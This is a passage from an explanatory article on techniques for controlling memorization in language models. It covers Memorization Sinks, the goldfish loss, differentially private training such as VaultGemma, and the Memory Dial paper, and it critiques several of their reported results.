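Switching off the memorization neurons made the validation loss worse still, and the damage increased as training went on. Although the general neurons had never received an update from a repeated story, they had come to depend on the memorization neurons' output, which Ghosal and colleagues call co-adaptation. For example, suppose the right output for some input is 10 and the memorization neurons contribute 3. Training then adjusts the general neurons to contribute 7, so switching off the memorization neurons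 leaves an output of 7 instead of 10.

They also prove that, in a simplified model, the result of switching off these neurons differs from a model that never saw the memorized example. The difference is at least proportional to

*N* *γ* (1 − *γ*)^*N*

where *γ* is the learning rate and *N* is the number of training steps since the model last saw the example. They say this predicts that co-adaptation will increase with more training, as it did in the experiment. But the expression grows only until *N* is about 1/*γ*, then shrinks towards zero. With a learning rate of 0.001, it peaks after about 1,000 steps. As a lower limit, it doesn't rule out further growth, but it doesn't predict it either.

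### A different set of neurons for each sequence

Memorization Sinks, the method that gives the paper its name, lets every story update the general neurons. In the main small experiment, all stories shared 70% of the neurons in each MLP layer, and the other 30% formed a pool of sink neurons. Each story had an identification number that determined which 30% of the pool was active for it, so the same story always activated the same sink neurons. With 4,096 neurons in a layer, each story used about 2,870 shared neurons and 370 sink neurons. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool.

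The shared neurons can memorize a story, but Ghosal and colleagues rely on other text to overwrite it between its appearances. Other text changes the shared neurons at every step, while a given sink neuron is active for only 30% of other stories. In an invented example, 100 appearances of a story each add 1 unit of memory to both groups, and each of 10,000 other updates erases 0.005 units from the neurons it affects. The shared neurons keep 50 of the 100 units, and the sink neurons keep 85.

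The actual difference may be larger, because once the sink neurons can predict a story, training on it produces only small updates, and the shared neurons relearn little of what they forget about it. General patterns don't fade from the shared neurons, because most stories reinforce them. Co-adaptation should also be weaker, since the shared neurons are active alongside a different set of sink neurons for each story and can't come to depend on any of them.

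In the small experiment, the Memorization Sinks model with its sink neurons removed had about the same validation loss as a model with standard training, and a lower loss than a model trained without the repeated stories. Standard training brought the loss on the repeated stories close to zero. The model without its sink neurons had about 66% of the loss of a model that hadn't memorized them, so its shared neurons retained about a third of the reduction in loss from memorization.

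Ghosal and colleagues then trained a 360-million-parameter model on one billion tokens and a 1.7-billion-parameter model on two billion. Most of the data was general text from the SlimPajama dataset, with 5,000 repeated TinyStories documents added. The method closed at least half the gap between the loss on the repeated stories and the loss on new ones. Its validation loss on new stories was close to that of standard training with the repetitions, and no higher than with training on each story once.

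This is the most direct evidence that a model can benefit from repeated text without keeping all of its memorization. The separation was only partial, though, since up to half of the gap remained. Ghosal and colleagues also tried as many as 12 arrangements of the sink neurons for each larger model, but only one setting for standard training. The 1.7B model was trained on little more than one token per parameter, so it was far from fully trained, and validation loss is a poor measure of arithmetic, knowledge of rare facts or other specific abilities.

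They measured only loss, not verbatim recall, so it is unclear whether a model with half its advantage left would still recite a few of the stories or none. They leave extraction attacks to future work.

The method also depends on recognizing repeated documents. It tolerated random errors in 10% of the identification numbers, but isolated memorization much less well with errors in 50%. In the larger models, each document's number came from a hash of its tokens, and changing even one word changes the hash. Two copies of a licence with different years would therefore activate different sink neurons, although models can memorize a text from its near-copies. A version that worked on web text would need to give near-copies the same number.

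### Leaving tokens out of the loss

The goldfish loss, a method from 2024, prevents recitation without setting aside any neurons. It leaves some tokens, say one in four, out of the training loss. The model still uses these tokens as context for later ones, but is never trained to predict them. A fixed rule based on the preceding tokens determines which to leave out, so every exact copy of a passage has the same gaps. If the gaps were random, the model would eventually be trained on every token of a frequently repeated passage.

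When the model recites a passage, it has to fill the gaps by ordinary prediction. A 50-token suffix with one token in four left out has about 12 gaps. If the model has a 60% chance of filling each one correctly, it completes the suffix about 0.2% of the time. Formulaic text is easier to complete because ordinary prediction fills its gaps correctly more often.

The model may still memorize the other three-quarters of the passage, so the method prevents exact recitation more reliably than it prevents storage. Near-copies weaken this method too, because a changed word can move the gaps that follow it, and the model can then learn from one copy what another leaves out.

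The main drawback is that the model learns from fewer predictions for the same amount of computation, a quarter fewer in this example. The method's developers reported little effect on standard tests. A version of it was used to train the full-scale Apertus models, whose recall didn't decline with offset, which suggests that the drawback is acceptable in practice. It doesn't show that performance was unaffected, since there is no otherwise identical Apertus model trained with the ordinary loss.

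### What differential privacy costs

Differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee instead. A training method satisfies it if adding or removing any one training example barely changes the probability of any result. For any two datasets *S* and *S′* that differ in one example, and any set of results *O*,

Pr[result from *S* is in *O*] ≤ *e*^*ε* × Pr[result from *S′* is in *O*] + *δ*

Smaller values of *ε* and *δ* give a stronger guarantee. Developers limit how much each example can contribute to an update, then add random noise to hide the remaining contribution.

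For example, Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in 2025, from scratch with an *ε* of 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens and a *δ* of about one in ten billion. If a model that never saw a sequence would produce its suffix once in a million attempts, a model trained privately on that sequence would produce it at most about 7.4 times in a million, because *e*² is about 7.4.

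The guarantee weakens quickly with repetition. If a passage appears in ten separate sequences, the factor is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too large to be a useful limit. The model may still not recite the passage, but the guarantee no longer rules it out. Differential privacy therefore protects best against memorizing rare text, and developers would also need to remove duplicates to extend the guarantee to repeated passages.

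Private training substantially reduces ability. In Google's own comparison, VaultGemma performs about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Feldman cites similar losses for image classifiers, whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographs of house numbers. The private models' errors were mostly on outliers or unusual examples, as expected from the long-tail argument.

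VaultGemma's lower performance is weak evidence of how much ability a model would have to lose to stop reciting, because the guarantee limits everything a model can learn from one sequence, including facts it would never recite verbatim. Suppose a single web page names a company's chief executive, and a model that hasn't seen the page would guess the name once in 10,000 attempts. With an *ε* of 2, training on the page can raise this to at most about 7.4 in 10,000, so the model can't learn the name, even if it would never have recited the page. The noise also makes it harder to learn patterns that appear in many sequences. A method that only prevents recitation avoids both of these problems.

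### Raising memorization on purpose

Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, took the opposite approach and increased memorization to see whether other abilities changed. They trained models on a mixture of two losses:

*L* = (1 − *α*) *L*_standard + *α* *L*_sharpened

The sharpened loss divides the model's token scores by 0.1 before converting them into probabilities, which multiplies every difference between scores by ten. Suppose there are two possible tokens and the correct one scores one point lower than the other. Its probability is 27% under the standard loss but less than 0.005% under the sharpened one, so training corrects the model much more strongly. If the correct token scores one point higher, its sharpened probability is above 99.99% and the correction almost disappears.

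The sharpened loss therefore concentrates on tokens that the model doesn't yet rank first, and greedy recitation requires the model to rank them first. Zhang and Emami attribute the effect to extra reinforcement for predictions that are already confident, but their gradient formula implies the reverse.

They trained six models, the smallest with 82 million parameters and the largest listed at 27 billion. The training data combined general text with 50 questions and answers from each of five multiple-choice tests. They held out another 950 questions from each test. As *α* rose from 0 to 1, accuracy on the training questions increased in all 30 combinations of model and test, by about 3 to 38 percentage points according to the fitted slopes. Accuracy on the held-out questions changed by no more than 0.7 points.

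Some of the detailed results don't fit together. The table gives accuracy on ARC-Easy for GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million parameters.

| Training loss | Seen questions | Unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard (*α* = 0) | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| Mixed (*α* = 0.3) | 69.1% | 64.4% |
| Mixed (*α* = 0.6) | 73.2% | 64.8% |
| Sharpened only | 67.4% | 62.0% |

Zhang and Emami present the last row as a separate baseline that their method outperforms. But when *α* is 1, their method uses only the sharpened loss, so it should be the same as that baseline. If it is, accuracy on the seen questions doesn't keep rising with *α*, and accuracy on the unseen ones does fall. Elsewhere in the paper, the same model's accuracy on unseen ARC questions is about 46%, not 63%.

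Zhang and Emami also interpret the perplexity gap between seen and unseen text backwards. Memorizing seen text should lower its perplexity and widen the gap. The gap shrank from 5.70 to 0.58 as *α* rose, but they take this as a sign of stronger memorization.

The models' general behaviour also changed, with their output becoming less varied. The average overlap between continuations sampled from the same prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.53.

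Even without these problems, the experiment could show only that a model can memorize more without affecting its other capabilities. With *α* at 0, the model trains in the ordinary way, and raising *α* can only increase memorization from there. A model with spare capacity might store 50 more answers without disturbing anything else, while the text it had already memorized still shared weights with its general abilities. Zhang and Emami acknowledge that they haven't cleanly isolated memorization from other capabilities. To show that a model can keep those capabilities while memorizing less, researchers would have to reduce memorization below the ordinary level, which Memory Dial can't do.
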